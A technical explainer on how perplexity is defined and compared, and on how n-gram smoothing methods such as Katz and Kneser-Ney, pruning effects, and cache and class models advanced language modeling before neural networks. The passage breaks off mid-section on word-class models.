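# Perplexity progress in language modeling before the transformer, from smoothed n-grams to LSTMs

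## What perplexity measures and when two scores can be compared

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Engineers wanted such models mainly for speech recognition, where the sound alone often leaves several word sequences possible, and also for machine translation, handwriting recognition and spelling correction. Between the 1980s and 2017, the models changed from tables of word counts to neural networks. Researchers tracked progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity fell a long way, but it is harder to establish how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from larger training texts and more computing, partly because many published perplexities cannot be compared directly.

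Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, trace the underlying mathematics to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 used the preceding one or two letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to predict whether the next would be a vowel or a consonant. Claude Shannon applied the method to English words in 1948. In the 1970s groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University independently built speech recognizers around n-gram models, which predict a word from the n−1 words before it using counts from a training corpus. The IBM group was the first to use the word "perplexity" for this work. The main families of models followed in roughly this order:

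- 1987 to 1995: better smoothing, which moves probability from word sequences seen in training to unseen ones. Slava Katz published one method in 1987, and Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney published another in 1995.
- 1988 to 1992: caches, which raise the probability of recently used words, and models that group words into classes.
- 2003: the feedforward neural model of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which reads a fixed number of preceding words.
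- 2010: the recurrent network of Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues, which reads word by word and carries a memory forward.
- 2012: language models built on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control its memory.
- 2017: the transformer, which soon displaced all of these.

### From word probabilities to perplexity

The probability of a whole text breaks down into one prediction per word. This is the chain rule of probability:

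P(w₁ w₂ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₘ are the words in order, and the upright bar means "given". The rule is exact for any model, but models differ in how they estimate the factors. A trigram model uses only the last two words of each history, while a recurrent network encodes the history as a list of numbers.

The product shrinks with every added word, so a long text always comes out less probable than a short one. Taking logarithms and averaging removes the effect of length. The result is the cross-entropy, or loss, which is the average negative log probability per word on a test text:

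H = −(1/m) × [log₂ P(w₁) + log₂ P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log₂ P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)]

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Perplexity undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = 2ᴴ = P(w₁ … wₘ)^(−1/m)

If H is in nats, the base is e instead of 2, and the perplexity is the same. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) gives the simplest interpretation, which is that a model that assigns equal probability to 100 words has a perplexity of 100. When the probabilities are unequal, perplexity is the effective number of choices. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although all three words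 remain possible at every step.

Jurafsky and Martin estimated a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, using 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For "i want english food", the model makes five predictions, one for each word and one for the end of the sentence.

| Prediction | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "i" at the start of a sentence | 0.25 | 2.00 |
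| "want" after "i" | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| "english" after "want" | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| "food" after "english" | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| end of sentence after "food" | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.000031, and the bits add up to about 15. That averages 3 bits for each of the five predictions, so the perplexity is 2³, or 8. The word "English" accounts for about two-thirds of the bits, since few callers asked for English food. A word with a probability of zero would make the perplexity infinite, so n-gram models need smoothing.

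### Percentages and bits

Papers usually report progress as a percentage cut in perplexity, which looks larger than the same gain in bits. A given percentage cut saves the same number of bits from any starting point, so a 10% cut saves 0.15 bits whether the model starts at 100 or at 1,000, and halving the perplexity always saves one bit. The saving is a modest share of the model's entropy, and that share falls as the starting perplexity rises. *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques* (Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues, 2011) reports that a 20% cut in perplexity removes 4.8% of the entropy from a start of 100 but only 3.6% from a start of 500. The headline result of *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) is a 35% cut in perplexity, which is a 10% cut in bits.

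| Fall in perplexity | Cut in perplexity | Bits before and after | Bits saved | Cut in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 90 | 10% | 6.64 to 6.49 | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| 100 to 80 | 20% | 6.64 to 6.32 | 0.32 | 4.8% |
| 500 to 400 | 20% | 8.97 to 8.64 | 0.32 | 3.6% |
| 67.6 to 43.8 (Chelba and colleagues) | 35% | 6.08 to 5.45 | 0.63 | 10.3% |
| 100 to 50 | 50% | 6.64 to 5.64 | 1.00 | 15.1% |

Goodman suspected that percentage reductions in perplexity were more popular because 20% sounds much better than 0.32 bits. Bits are more practical because successive reductions can be added together, and a score in bits is the average number of bits per word that an optimal compression program would need to store the test text with the model's help. A percentage reduction in either measure also depends on the baseline, and many authors chose a weak one.

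Neither unit measures how useful a model is. Lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a task, but does not guarantee it. Goodman notes, for example, that caches bring relatively large perplexity improvements but relatively small reductions in speech recognition errors.

### The floor under perplexity

No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary prose, because what people write is only partly predictable. The entropy of a text source is the average uncertainty per symbol, in bits, that remains even for the best possible predictor. A model's cross-entropy is at least that large, and the difference measures the model's inaccuracy. Nobody knows the true entropy of English. The definition also assumes that the source's statistics do not change over time, which Jurafsky and Martin note is not true of natural language.

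In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed a passage one letter at a time, from an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, and kept guessing until each letter was right. Shannon kept only the number of guesses each letter took. In principle, an identical twin who guessed in the same order could rebuild the passage from these numbers, so their entropy gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower bound from the frequencies of the guess numbers. With about 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 letters in 100 at the first attempt, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

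The experiment used only a hundred samples for each length of context, all from a single biography of Jefferson. The results are noisy, since the upper bound rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject knows six preceding letters instead of five, and with perfect data more context could never raise it. The range is also very wide when converted to words. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, plus a space, it runs from about 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word, or a perplexity between about 10 and 140.

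Four decades later, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM replaced Shannon's human subject with a language model. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), they trained a trigram model on 583 million words and tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of varied prose first printed in 1961. The model had to predict every printable character, including capitals and punctuation. Its cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character, with 1.61 bits from predicting the words and the rest from the spelling of unknown words, capitalization and spacing. This is higher than Shannon's upper bound, but the text was different and the alphabet much larger. Brown and colleagues thought people probably predict English better than their simple model.

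The percentages in the table above give each reduction as a share of total entropy, but only the entropy above the floor can be removed. Suppose the best possible perplexity on some test text were 50. A model at 100 would then have one bit left to remove, and a fall to 90 would remove 15% of that bit, compared with 2.3% of its total entropy. Nobody can calculate the true share because the floor is unknown, but a saving of a tenth of a bit probably matters more late in the history than at the start.

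### What has to match

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, so scores can be used to rank models only if everything else stays fixed. For example, Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on the same 1.5 million words, using the same vocabulary. The 2024 draft of *N-gram Language Models* gives the vocabulary size as 19,979 words. The unigram model, which uses word frequencies and no context, scored 962, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109. The first word of context lowered cross-entropy by 2.5 bits per word, and the second lowered it by another 0.64.

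Differences in perplexity are meaningful only when the models are scored on the same test text. Mikolov and colleagues report that perplexities can exceed 1,000 on tasks with little training data and a large vocabulary, while values below 100 are common on easy tasks. The model's builders must also keep the test text out of training, and information about it can leak into the model in subtle ways. Brown and colleagues observed that their own figure would have been noticeably lower if they had restricted the model to the characters in the test sample, and lower still if they had restricted it to the sample's vocabulary.

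Differences in vocabulary cause the most trouble when comparing perplexities. A word-level model has a fixed list of words, and new text nearly always contains others. Google's *Measuring Perplexity, Out-of-Vocabulary Rate, and N-gram Hit-Ratios* (2013) replaces every such word with a single unknown-word token and scores the prediction of that token like any other. Goodman instead left unknown words out of the calculation. Both conventions lower perplexity because the model doesn't have to identify the rare words outside its list, and the reduction grows as the vocabulary shrinks.

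The restaurant sentence shows how large the effect can be. If "english" and many other uncommon words are deleted from the vocabulary, the unknown-word token that replaces them might follow "want" with a probability of 0.1, because it pools their probabilities. If the other four probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of the sentence drops from 8 to 3.2. The score improves only because the model no longer distinguishes "english" from the other deleted words, not because the model is better.

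Paul and Baker report in *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus* (1992) that the 5,000 most frequent words cover 91.7% of running newspaper text, 20,000 cover 97.7% and 64,000 cover 99.6%. With a 5,000-word vocabulary, the unknown-word token would make up 8.3% of the text, more than the 7.1% that Shannon gives for "the", the most common word in English. Roh, Oh and Lee proposed a score that corrects for vocabulary size in *Unigram-Normalized Perplexity as a Language Model Performance Measure with Different Vocabulary Sizes* (2020), but it came too late for the papers of this period.

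Sentence ends and punctuation can change perplexity considerably. Alpha Cephei's *Very simple but very important thing to properly model the language* (2014) describes a test that changed only the line breaks, keeping the same model and words. Joining every two lines of a 1.76-million-word text halved the number of sentence ends, from 107,247 to 53,624, and raised the perplexity from 158 to 183. The total log probability barely changed, but the average got worse because it no longer included about 54,000 easy predictions. When the calculation left sentence ends out of the word count, the perplexity was 216 before the lines were joined and 215 after. In the restaurant example, dropping the sentence end raises the perplexity from 8 to 12.

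Punctuation marks, which many corpora treat as words, change the average too. Paul and Baker prepared their newspaper text with and without punctuation, and the version without it is about 10% shorter. Capitalization matters because it changes the size of the vocabulary. Ignoring case in the same text reduced the number of distinct words from 210,000 to 173,000.

Some models predict characters or fragments of words (subwords) instead of whole words. Their perplexities are lower for the trivial reason that each prediction covers less text. The 1.75 bits per character of Brown and colleagues amount to a character perplexity of 3.4. Over the corpus's 1,014,312 words, the same result is about 10.3 bits per word, or a perplexity above 1,200. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* gives the conversion, which holds the total loss constant and divides it by a different number of units:

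perplexity per word = (perplexity per subword)^(number of subwords ÷ number of words)

A subword model with a perplexity of 20 that uses 1.3 subwords per word has a word perplexity of 20^1.3, or about 49. The conversion is valid only if both models assign a probability to the complete text, so it fails if either one uses an unknown-word token.

Scores also depend on how far back a model may look. If the test sentences are in their original order, a cache model or a recurrent network can use earlier sentences about the same subject, which lowers its perplexity. A model that starts afresh at every sentence has a harder task on the same words. A comparison of algorithms also requires that the models were trained on the same text, ideally with a similar amount of computing.

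### The corpora

Most results in this history come from a few corpora with different rules, so a perplexity of 80 on one cannot be compared directly with 80 on another.

Goodman's experiments use the North American Business news corpus, with training sets of 100,000 to about 284 million words and a vocabulary of 58,546. The perplexity scores include end-of-sentence, end-of-paragraph and end-of-article markers but exclude unknown words.

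The Penn Treebank (PTB) is a much smaller set of *Wall Street Journal* text, with 930,000 words for training, 74,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing. Its vocabulary has 10,000 words, and a single token replaces every other word. Mikolov and colleagues valued it because many researchers had used the same split and vocabulary, which was rare in the field.

The One Billion Word benchmark (1BW) contains about 0.8 billion words, down from 2.9 billion before Chelba and colleagues removed duplicate sentences. Its vocabulary of 793,471 words covers all but 0.28% of the words in the test set. The sentences are in random order, so the previous sentence doesn't help a model predict the next one.

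WikiText-103, which Stephen Merity and colleagues introduced in 2016, contains about 103 million training words from Wikipedia articles and has a vocabulary of roughly 268,000. It keeps whole articles in their original order, so models that can use long stretches of earlier text have an advantage.

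## Smoothing word counts, from Katz to Kneser-Ney

The n-gram model was the standard language model until neural networks replaced it, and researchers usually compared new models against it. Its performance depends heavily on smoothing. Chen and Goodman found in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (1999) that a mediocre smoothing method can be worse than the best one by 0.2 bits per word or more, even with the same counts.

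The simplest estimate of an n-gram probability is a relative frequency:

P(w | h) = c(h w) / c(h)

Here h is the context (the preceding n−1 words), c(h) is the number of times h occurs in the training text, and c(h w) is the number of times the word w follows h. The formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, because no other n-gram probabilities would make the training text more probable.

Most possible sequences, however, never occur in training. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion trigrams, while a text of 100 million words contains at most 100 million of them. In Goodman's example, the training text might contain "party on" 20 times but never followed by "Tuesday". The estimate for "Tuesday" is then zero, and a speech recognizer could not output "party on Tuesday" however clear the recording. Other estimates are too high. If "party on Stan Chen's birthday" occurs once, the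 estimate for "Stan" after "party on" is one in 20.

The oldest remedy is to add a constant δ to every count:

P(w | h) = (c(h w) + δ) / (c(h) + δV)

V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding δ to every count removes the zeros, but it can give far too much probability to unseen sequences. With δ = 1 and Goodman's vocabulary of 58,546 words, if a context occurs 20 times, the words that never followed it would get more than 99.9% of the probability. A smaller δ helps, but all the unseen words still get equal shares. Better methods use shorter contexts to estimate which unseen words are more likely.

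### Interpolation and Katz back-off

Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed interpolation in 1980. It averages the estimates from longer and shorter contexts:

P(w | h) = λ × c(h w)/c(h) + (1 − λ) × P(w | h′)

The shorter context h′ is h without its earliest word, so a trigram estimate is mixed with a bigram estimate, which is itself mixed with a unigram estimate. The last step can mix in a uniform probability of 1/V so that no word gets zero probability.

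The weights λ have to be estimated on held-out text, which is kept out of training. If they were estimated on the training text, the longest context would get all the weight because it always fits that text best. A context that occurs thousands of times should also have a larger λ than one that occurs twice, so a single weight for all contexts works poorly. But few contexts occur often enough to estimate a separate weight for each, so Lalit Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer grouped contexts with similar counts and gave each group one weight.

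Interpolation cuts every count after a given context by the same percentage. If λ is 0.8, a count of 1 becomes 0.8 and a count of 100 becomes 80, although the larger count is much more reliable. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, derives the cut from the data instead. It replaces a count of r with

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

where nᵣ is the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 bigrams that occur once, 250 that occur twice, 110 that occur three times and 60 that occur four times. The adjusted counts for one, two and three occurrences are then 0.5, 1.32 and 2.18. The discounts are 0.5, 0.68 and 0.82, so they grow much more slowly than the counts.

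The discounts free a total probability of n₁/N, where N is the number of n-gram occurrences in the training text. This fraction, the share of occurrences that belong to n-grams seen only once, predicts how often new text will contain an n-gram that never occurred in training. It does not determine how to divide this probability among the unseen n-grams.

Slava Katz's method of 1987 divides it according to the shorter context. For a bigram, where v is the preceding word:

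- P(w | v) = r*/c(v), if the pair "v w" occurred r times in training and r is at least 1
- P(w | v) = α(v) × P(w), if the pair never occurred

The back-off weight α(v) makes the probabilities after v add up to 1. Katz suggested leaving counts above five unchanged, since they are reliable, and adjusting the Good-Turing discounts on smaller counts so that they still free the right amount of probability for unseen bigrams. A trigram model backs off to the bigram model in the same way.

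### Absolute discounting and Kneser-Ney

For counts of three or more, the Good-Turing discount is nearly constant. Absolute discounting, which Hermann Ney and Ute Essen introduced in 1991, simply subtracts a fixed amount D, between 0 and 1, from every count above zero:

P(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0)/c(h) + [D × N(h •)/c(h)] × P(w | h′)

N(h •) is the number of different words that follow h in the training data. The discounts free up the probability in square brackets, which becomes the weight of the shorter context. Ney and colleagues suggested D = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), which gives 0.67 for the bigram counts above.

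Reinhard Kneser and Ney kept this discount in 1995 but changed the lower-order estimate, meaning the one based on the shorter context. It has most influence when the longer context has few or no counts, so it should be accurate in those cases. The frequency of a word can be a bad guide there. "Francisco" is common in newspaper text, but nearly always after "San", where the bigram count already predicts it. Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore counts the different words that precede a word, and ignores how often each one does:

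P_KN(w) = N(• w) / N(• •)

N(• w) is the number of different words that precede w, and N(• •) is the number of different bigrams in the training text.

For example, a training text might contain 1,000 word pairs, 500 of them distinct. "Francisco" occurs ten times, always after "San". "Tuesday" occurs four times, after "last", "next", "every" and "until". The model must predict the word after "on". In training, "on" occurred 20 times and was followed by 12 different words, but never by "Francisco" or "Tuesday". With D = 0.75, the weight of the lower-order estimate is 0.75 × 12/20, or 0.45.

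| | "Francisco" | "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 10 | 4 |
| Different preceding words | 1 | 4 |
| Lower-order estimate from frequency | 10/1,000 = 0.010 | 4/1,000 = 0.004 |
| Lower-order estimate in Kneser-Ney | 1/500 = 0.002 | 4/500 = 0.008 |
| Probability after "on", absolute discounting | 0.0045 | 0.0018 |
| Probability after "on", Kneser-Ney | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |

Absolute discounting makes "on Francisco" two and a half times as probable as "on Tuesday". Kneser-Ney instead makes "on Tuesday" four times as probable as "on Francisco", and each time "on Tuesday" occurs, it uses one bit less than absolute discounting does. If the preceding word were new to the model, Kneser-Ney would use its lower-order estimates in full, 0.002 for "Francisco" and 0.008 for "Tuesday".

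The change barely lowers the probability of "Francisco" after "San". If "San" occurs 12 times with three different words after it, the probability is 0.771 with Kneser-Ney and 0.773 with absolute discounting.

Kneser and Ney derived their estimate from a constraint. Averaged over all the contexts in the training text, the model should predict each word as often as it actually occurs there. Chen and Goodman show that for an interpolated bigram model this means

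c(w) = c(w) − D × N(• w) + D × N(• •) × P(w)

The first two terms on the right together give the word's count after discounting, and the third is the amount added back through the lower-order estimate P(w). Solving for P(w) gives the Kneser-Ney ratio.

In the example, discounting leaves "Francisco" with 9.25 of its ten occurrences. A frequency-based estimate adds back 0.75 × 500 × 0.010, or 3.75, so the model predicts "Francisco" 13 times instead of ten. It predicts "Tuesday" only 2.5 times instead of four. The Kneser-Ney estimates add back 0.75 for "Francisco" and 3 for "Tuesday", which restores both totals. In a trigram model, the bigram and unigram levels both use counts of different preceding words.

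### Three forms of Kneser-Ney

The original form of 1995 is a back-off model. It uses the shorter context only for words that never followed the longer one:

- P(w | h) = (c(h w) − D)/c(h), if c(h w) is above zero
- P(w | h) = γ(h) × P_KN(w | h′), otherwise

Here γ(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Interpolated Kneser-Ney adds the lower-order estimate for every word:

P(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0)/c(h) + [D × N(h •)/c(h)] × P_KN(w | h′)

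Both forms use the shorter context for unseen words, but only the interpolated form also uses it for words that did occur. Suppose that "on" was followed once by "Stan", which never follows any other word, and once by "Monday", which follows ten different words. The back-off form gives both words a probability of (1 − 0.75)/20, or 0.0125. The interpolated form gives "Stan" 0.0134 and "Monday" 0.0215. One occurrence is weak evidence, and the lower-order estimate helps separate a chance pairing from a common one.

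Chen and Goodman's modified Kneser-Ney is interpolated too, but it has separate discounts for words that followed the context once, twice, and three or more times. With Y = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), these formulas estimate the discounts:

- D₁ = 1 − 2Y × n₂/n₁
- D₂ = 2 − 3Y × n₃/n₂
- D₃₊ = 3 − 4Y × n₄/n₃

For the bigram counts in the Good-Turing example they come to 0.67, 1.12 and 1.55. Tuning the discounts on held-out text works slightly better.

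### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Earlier papers had usually compared two methods on one or two corpora, with a single training set size. Katz's evaluation used one training corpus and 100 test sentences. Chen and Goodman tested 14 implementations on four corpora, with training sets ranging from 100 sentences to 10 million on the largest corpus.

| Corpus | Text | Words | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
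| Brown | varied prose | 1 million | 53,850 |
| Switchboard | telephone conversations | 3 million | 9,800 |
| Broadcast News | television and radio transcripts | 130 million | 50,000 |
| North American Business news | newspapers and newswire | 243 million | 20,000 |

Each test set had 2,500 sentences, or roughly 50,000 words. Chen and Goodman tuned every method's parameters by automatic search on separate held-out text. The comparison would have meant little without this tuning, because a badly chosen parameter could worsen a result by anywhere from a few hundredths of a bit to more than a bit.

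The baseline was simple interpolation with one weight for each n-gram order. Kneser-Ney and its variants beat every other method on every corpus and at every training size, for both bigrams and trigrams, and the modified form consistently beat the original. The best method's cross-entropy was 0.2 bits lower than a mediocre method's, which corresponds to a 13% lower perplexity. In speech recognition tests with 20 trigram models, each one-bit reduction in cross-entropy lowered the word error rate by about 5.4 percentage points, so a 0.2-bit reduction lowered it by about one point.

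Katz smoothing and the full version of Jelinek-Mercer interpolation generally came next. For trigrams on the two large news corpora, Jelinek-Mercer was better with fewer than about 50,000 to 100,000 training sentences, and Katz was better with more. Katz had concluded from a single corpus that his method did at least as well as Jelinek-Mercer, but this is true only for larger training sets. Adding a constant was much worse than the baseline unless training data was plentiful.

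Most of the results come from a single run, but the ranking of the methods looks reliable. When Chen and Goodman repeated some experiments on ten separate portions of Broadcast News, each method's loss varied between portions about as much as the methods differed from one another. Each method's difference from the baseline varied far less, because an easy test set lowers the loss of every method.

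To explain the ranking, Chen and Goodman trained models on 75 million words and grouped the trigrams in a test text of about 10 million words by how often each had occurred in training. They checked whether each method gave every group the right total probability and how well it divided that total within the group.

Katz smoothing got the totals about right, as expected from its use of the Good-Turing estimate. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing gave too much probability to rare trigrams because its discounts grow in proportion to the count. The ideal discount rises quickly over the first few counts and then levels off, so modified Kneser-Ney benefits from separate discounts for counts of one and two.

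Kneser-Ney led because of how it divided probability among trigrams with the same count, especially those with a count of zero. Even with 10 million training sentences, trigrams that had never occurred in training accounted for about 40% of the baseline's total loss. Katz and a back-off version of Witten-Bell smoothing, a method from text compression, performed worst on trigrams with low nonzero counts. They were the only two back-off models in that part of the comparison.

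Overall, however, back-off performed better than interpolation on large training sets with absolute discounting, and throughout with Witten-Bell. Back-off models tended to give each group a total closer to the ideal, which could outweigh how poorly they divided that total within the group. Chen and Goodman concluded that the changed lower-order estimate mattered more than any other feature they studied.

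### Why Katz smoothing stalls beyond trigrams

Longer sequences are more likely to have occurred only once. If a five-word sequence occurs once, Katz smoothing estimates its probability from that count and does not use the shorter contexts, even if they occurred thousands of times. Interpolated Kneser-Ney still gives the shorter contexts a large weight.

Goodman tested both methods with n from 1 to 10 and with n = 20. Katz smoothing did best at around n = 3 and then got worse. Interpolated Kneser-Ney improved or stayed level all the way to 20. With 100,000 training words it stopped improving at about trigrams, but with 280 million words even going from 6-grams to 7-grams lowered entropy by 0.01 bits. This probably explains why some earlier researchers had found little benefit in longer contexts.

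The limit for Katz smoothing depends on the amount of training text. In *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search*, Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues used 230 billion words of Google queries. Their Katz-smoothed 5-gram model had a perplexity of 108, compared with 132 for a trigram model, a reduction of 0.29 bits per word. Their task was easier because about 77% of the five-word sequences in the test queries had occurred in training, and because the 5-gram model left out the rarest long sequences, which Katz smoothing handles worst.

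### The reversal under pruning

A full n-gram model can be too large for a phone or a fast speech recognizer, so engineers prune it by deleting most of its n-grams. On the One Billion Word benchmark, Chelba and colleagues pruned two 5-gram models from 1.1 billion n-grams to 15 million, about 1.4% of the original, and the ranking of the two smoothing methods reversed.

| Smoothing | Perplexity with 1.1 billion n-grams | Perplexity with 15 million n-grams | Bits lost |
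|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated Kneser-Ney | 67.6 | 243.2 | 1.85 |
| Katz | 79.9 | 127.5 | 0.67 |

Kneser-Ney was 0.24 bits better before entropy pruning and 0.93 bits worse after it. Entropy pruning deletes the n-grams whose removal changes the model's predictions least. For each n-gram, it compares the stored probability with the back-off estimate that would replace it, and weights the difference by the probability of the context.

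Roark, Allauzen and Riley (2013), in *Smoothed marginal distribution constraints for language modeling*, give two reasons why this goes wrong with Kneser-Ney. First, pruning programs usually calculate a context's probability from the model's own lower-order estimates, which in Kneser-Ney do not measure frequency. In the example above, the context "Francisco" would get a probability of 0.002 when its real frequency is 0.010, so the program would give too little weight to the word pairs that begin with "Francisco" and delete too many of them.

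The second reason is probably more important. The lower-order estimate for "Francisco" is low because the pair "San Francisco" is stored separately. If pruning deletes that pair, the model falls back on 0.002 after "San", the one place where "Francisco" is likely. A frequency-based estimate would be five times as high, which would reduce the log loss by 2.3 bits each time, given the same back-off weight. Entropy pruning would normally keep such a frequent pair, but it deletes many rarer ones with the same pattern.

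A separate experiment in *Study on interaction between entropy pruning and kneser-ney smoothing* (2010), by Chelba, Brants and colleagues, supports this explanation. Roark and colleagues reprint its perplexities for 4-gram models trained on 128 million words of Broadcast News. Pruning reduced each model to about 1.3% of its original 31 million n-grams.

| Smoothing | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
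| Absolute discounting, back-off | 120.5 | 197.3 |
| Katz | 119.8 | 198.1 |
| Kneser-Ney, back-off | 114.5 | 285.1 |
| Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 115.8 | 274.3 |
| Modified Kneser-Ney, interpolated | 112.8 | 270.7 |

Absolute discounting and Kneser-Ney differ mainly in their lower-order estimates, yet only the Kneser-Ney models deteriorated severely when heavily pruned. Interpolation made little difference. Kneser-Ney's lower-order estimates therefore explain both why it is the best method for a full model and why it is the worst for a heavily pruned one.

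Mild pruning does not have this effect. When Chen and Goodman dropped the trigrams that occurred only once, Kneser-Ney lost a little accuracy but stayed ahead.

Google's voice search had to prune much harder, to about 0.1% of the full model. Chelba and colleagues found that this raised perplexity by 135% with Kneser-Ney and by 65% with other methods, and they chose Katz smoothing. *Pruning of KN-smoothed models* (Stolcke, 2010) announced an option in the SRILM toolkit to calculate context probabilities from a second model with a different kind of smoothing, which addresses only the first cause. Roark and colleagues instead pruned a model that used another smoothing method, then applied a constraint like Kneser and Ney's to the remaining n-grams, which lowered both perplexity and word errors.

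A pruned Kneser-Ney model is therefore a very weak baseline. On the One Billion Word benchmark, a new model with a perplexity of 120 would have half the perplexity of the pruned Kneser-Ney model, but it would barely beat pruned Katz and would be far worse than either unpruned model.

### Bayesian and neural descendants

Kneser and Ney's estimate also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before any words are counted. In 1995, David MacKay and Linda Peto proposed a hierarchical model in which the prior for each context is centred on the probabilities for the next shorter context. They used Dirichlet priors, which add imaginary counts but do not subtract a discount. On about two million words, their method did slightly worse than Jelinek-Mercer.

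In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes* (2006), Yee Whye Teh replaced the Dirichlet prior with one that includes a discount. When a word follows a context several times, Teh's model counts only some of those occurrences as evidence for the shorter context and treats the rest as repeats. If it always counts exactly one, and a second parameter of the prior is zero, the result is interpolated Kneser-Ney. Counting different preceding words therefore approximates Bayesian inference in this model. As a word's count in a context rises, the full model passes more occurrences on to the shorter context and subtracts a larger discount, much like the separate discounts in modified Kneser-Ney.

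Researchers still combine these methods with neural networks. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, averaged a bigram model's predictions after each word with its predictions after words of similar meaning. They found the similar words using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in neural models. With 50 similar words, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from about 700 to 520 (0.43 bits) for a model that adds a small constant to each count, but only from about 310 to 295 (0.07 bits) for Kneser-Ney. Word similarity therefore improved Kneser-Ney much less, at least in a bigram model.

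Smoothing can also emerge in a neural network through training. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences of five symbols, in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The networks predicted the next symbol by finding earlier occurrences of the same context in the sequence. They also gave some weight to partial matches, much like Jelinek-Mercer interpolation, except that the weights depended on the matches available. Large language models may do something similar, but these experiments did not test that.

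*The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues, 2024) turned n-gram smoothing methods into regularizers, changes to the training objective that reduce overfitting. It proved that label smoothing, a common regularizer for neural models, is equivalent to adding a constant to n-gram counts. The new regularizers matched and sometimes beat label smoothing in language modeling and translation.

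Other projects use smoothed n-grams directly. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) measures the information in speech using transformers and n-gram models smoothed with interpolated absolute discounting. *iPhoneme* (2026) describes a system that decodes speech sounds from the brain signals of people with the motor neuron disease ALS. A 6-gram model of sound sequences with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing raised the system's accuracy from 89.38% to 90.02% and its delay from 45 to 65 milliseconds.

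## Caches, word classes and longer contexts added to smoothed n-grams

Kneser-Ney smoothing makes better use of word counts, but it does not fix the trigram model's other limits. A trigram model ignores everything before the last two words, treats "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" as unrelated, and makes the same predictions in a sports report as in a stock-market report. From the late 1980s, researchers added components to address them, usually testing one addition at a time against a plain trigram.

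Goodman reimplemented the main additions and tested them separately and together, using 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and about 284 million words of training text. The vocabulary was 58,546 words throughout, and the baseline was a Katz trigram that kept every count. A search program tuned all of each model's parameters jointly on held-out text. The test set had only 20,000 words, but it consisted of every fiftieth sentence from a million words of text, so no single article could dominate it.

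### Longer contexts and skipping

The most obvious way to improve an n-gram model is to lengthen its context. With Kneser-Ney smoothing and the full training set, moving from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered entropy by 0.06 bits. Moving to 6-grams lowered it by only another 0.02 bits, so Goodman built the larger models on 5-grams.

The longer the context, the less likely it is to have occurred in training. Skipping models handle this by leaving out one of its words. Suppose the model must predict "time" after "show John a good", and the training text contains only "show Stan a good time". An ordinary 5-gram model falls back to "John a good" and then to "a good", which predicts "time" only weakly. A skipping model ignores the name and uses "show … a good", which is a much stronger predictor. The final prediction interpolates the ordinary and skipping estimates.

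Goodman's preferred skipping model added three contexts to the 5-gram, one omitting the last word, one the second-last and one the third-last. A much larger set of arrangements reduced entropy by less than another 0.01 bits. The reduction from skipping stayed below 0.1 bits and peaked at around 10 million training words, presumably because a 5-gram model trained on more text encounters fewer unseen contexts.

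### Word classes

A class model groups similar words and pools their counts. It first predicts the class of the next word from the classes of the two preceding words, u and v, and then predicts the word from its class:

P(w | u v) = P(C(w) | C(u) C(v)) × P(w | C(w))

*Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language* (Brown, deSouza and colleagues, 1992) sorted 260,741 words into 1,000 classes using only counts of adjacent words in 366 million words of text. The algorithm starts with the 1,000 most frequent words, each in its own class. It then adds the other words one at a time, and after each addition merges the two classes whose merger loses the least information about which class follows which. One resulting class contained days of the week and another contained family members. A third consisted of "that", "tha" and "theat", because the typing errors occurred in the same contexts as the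 correct word.

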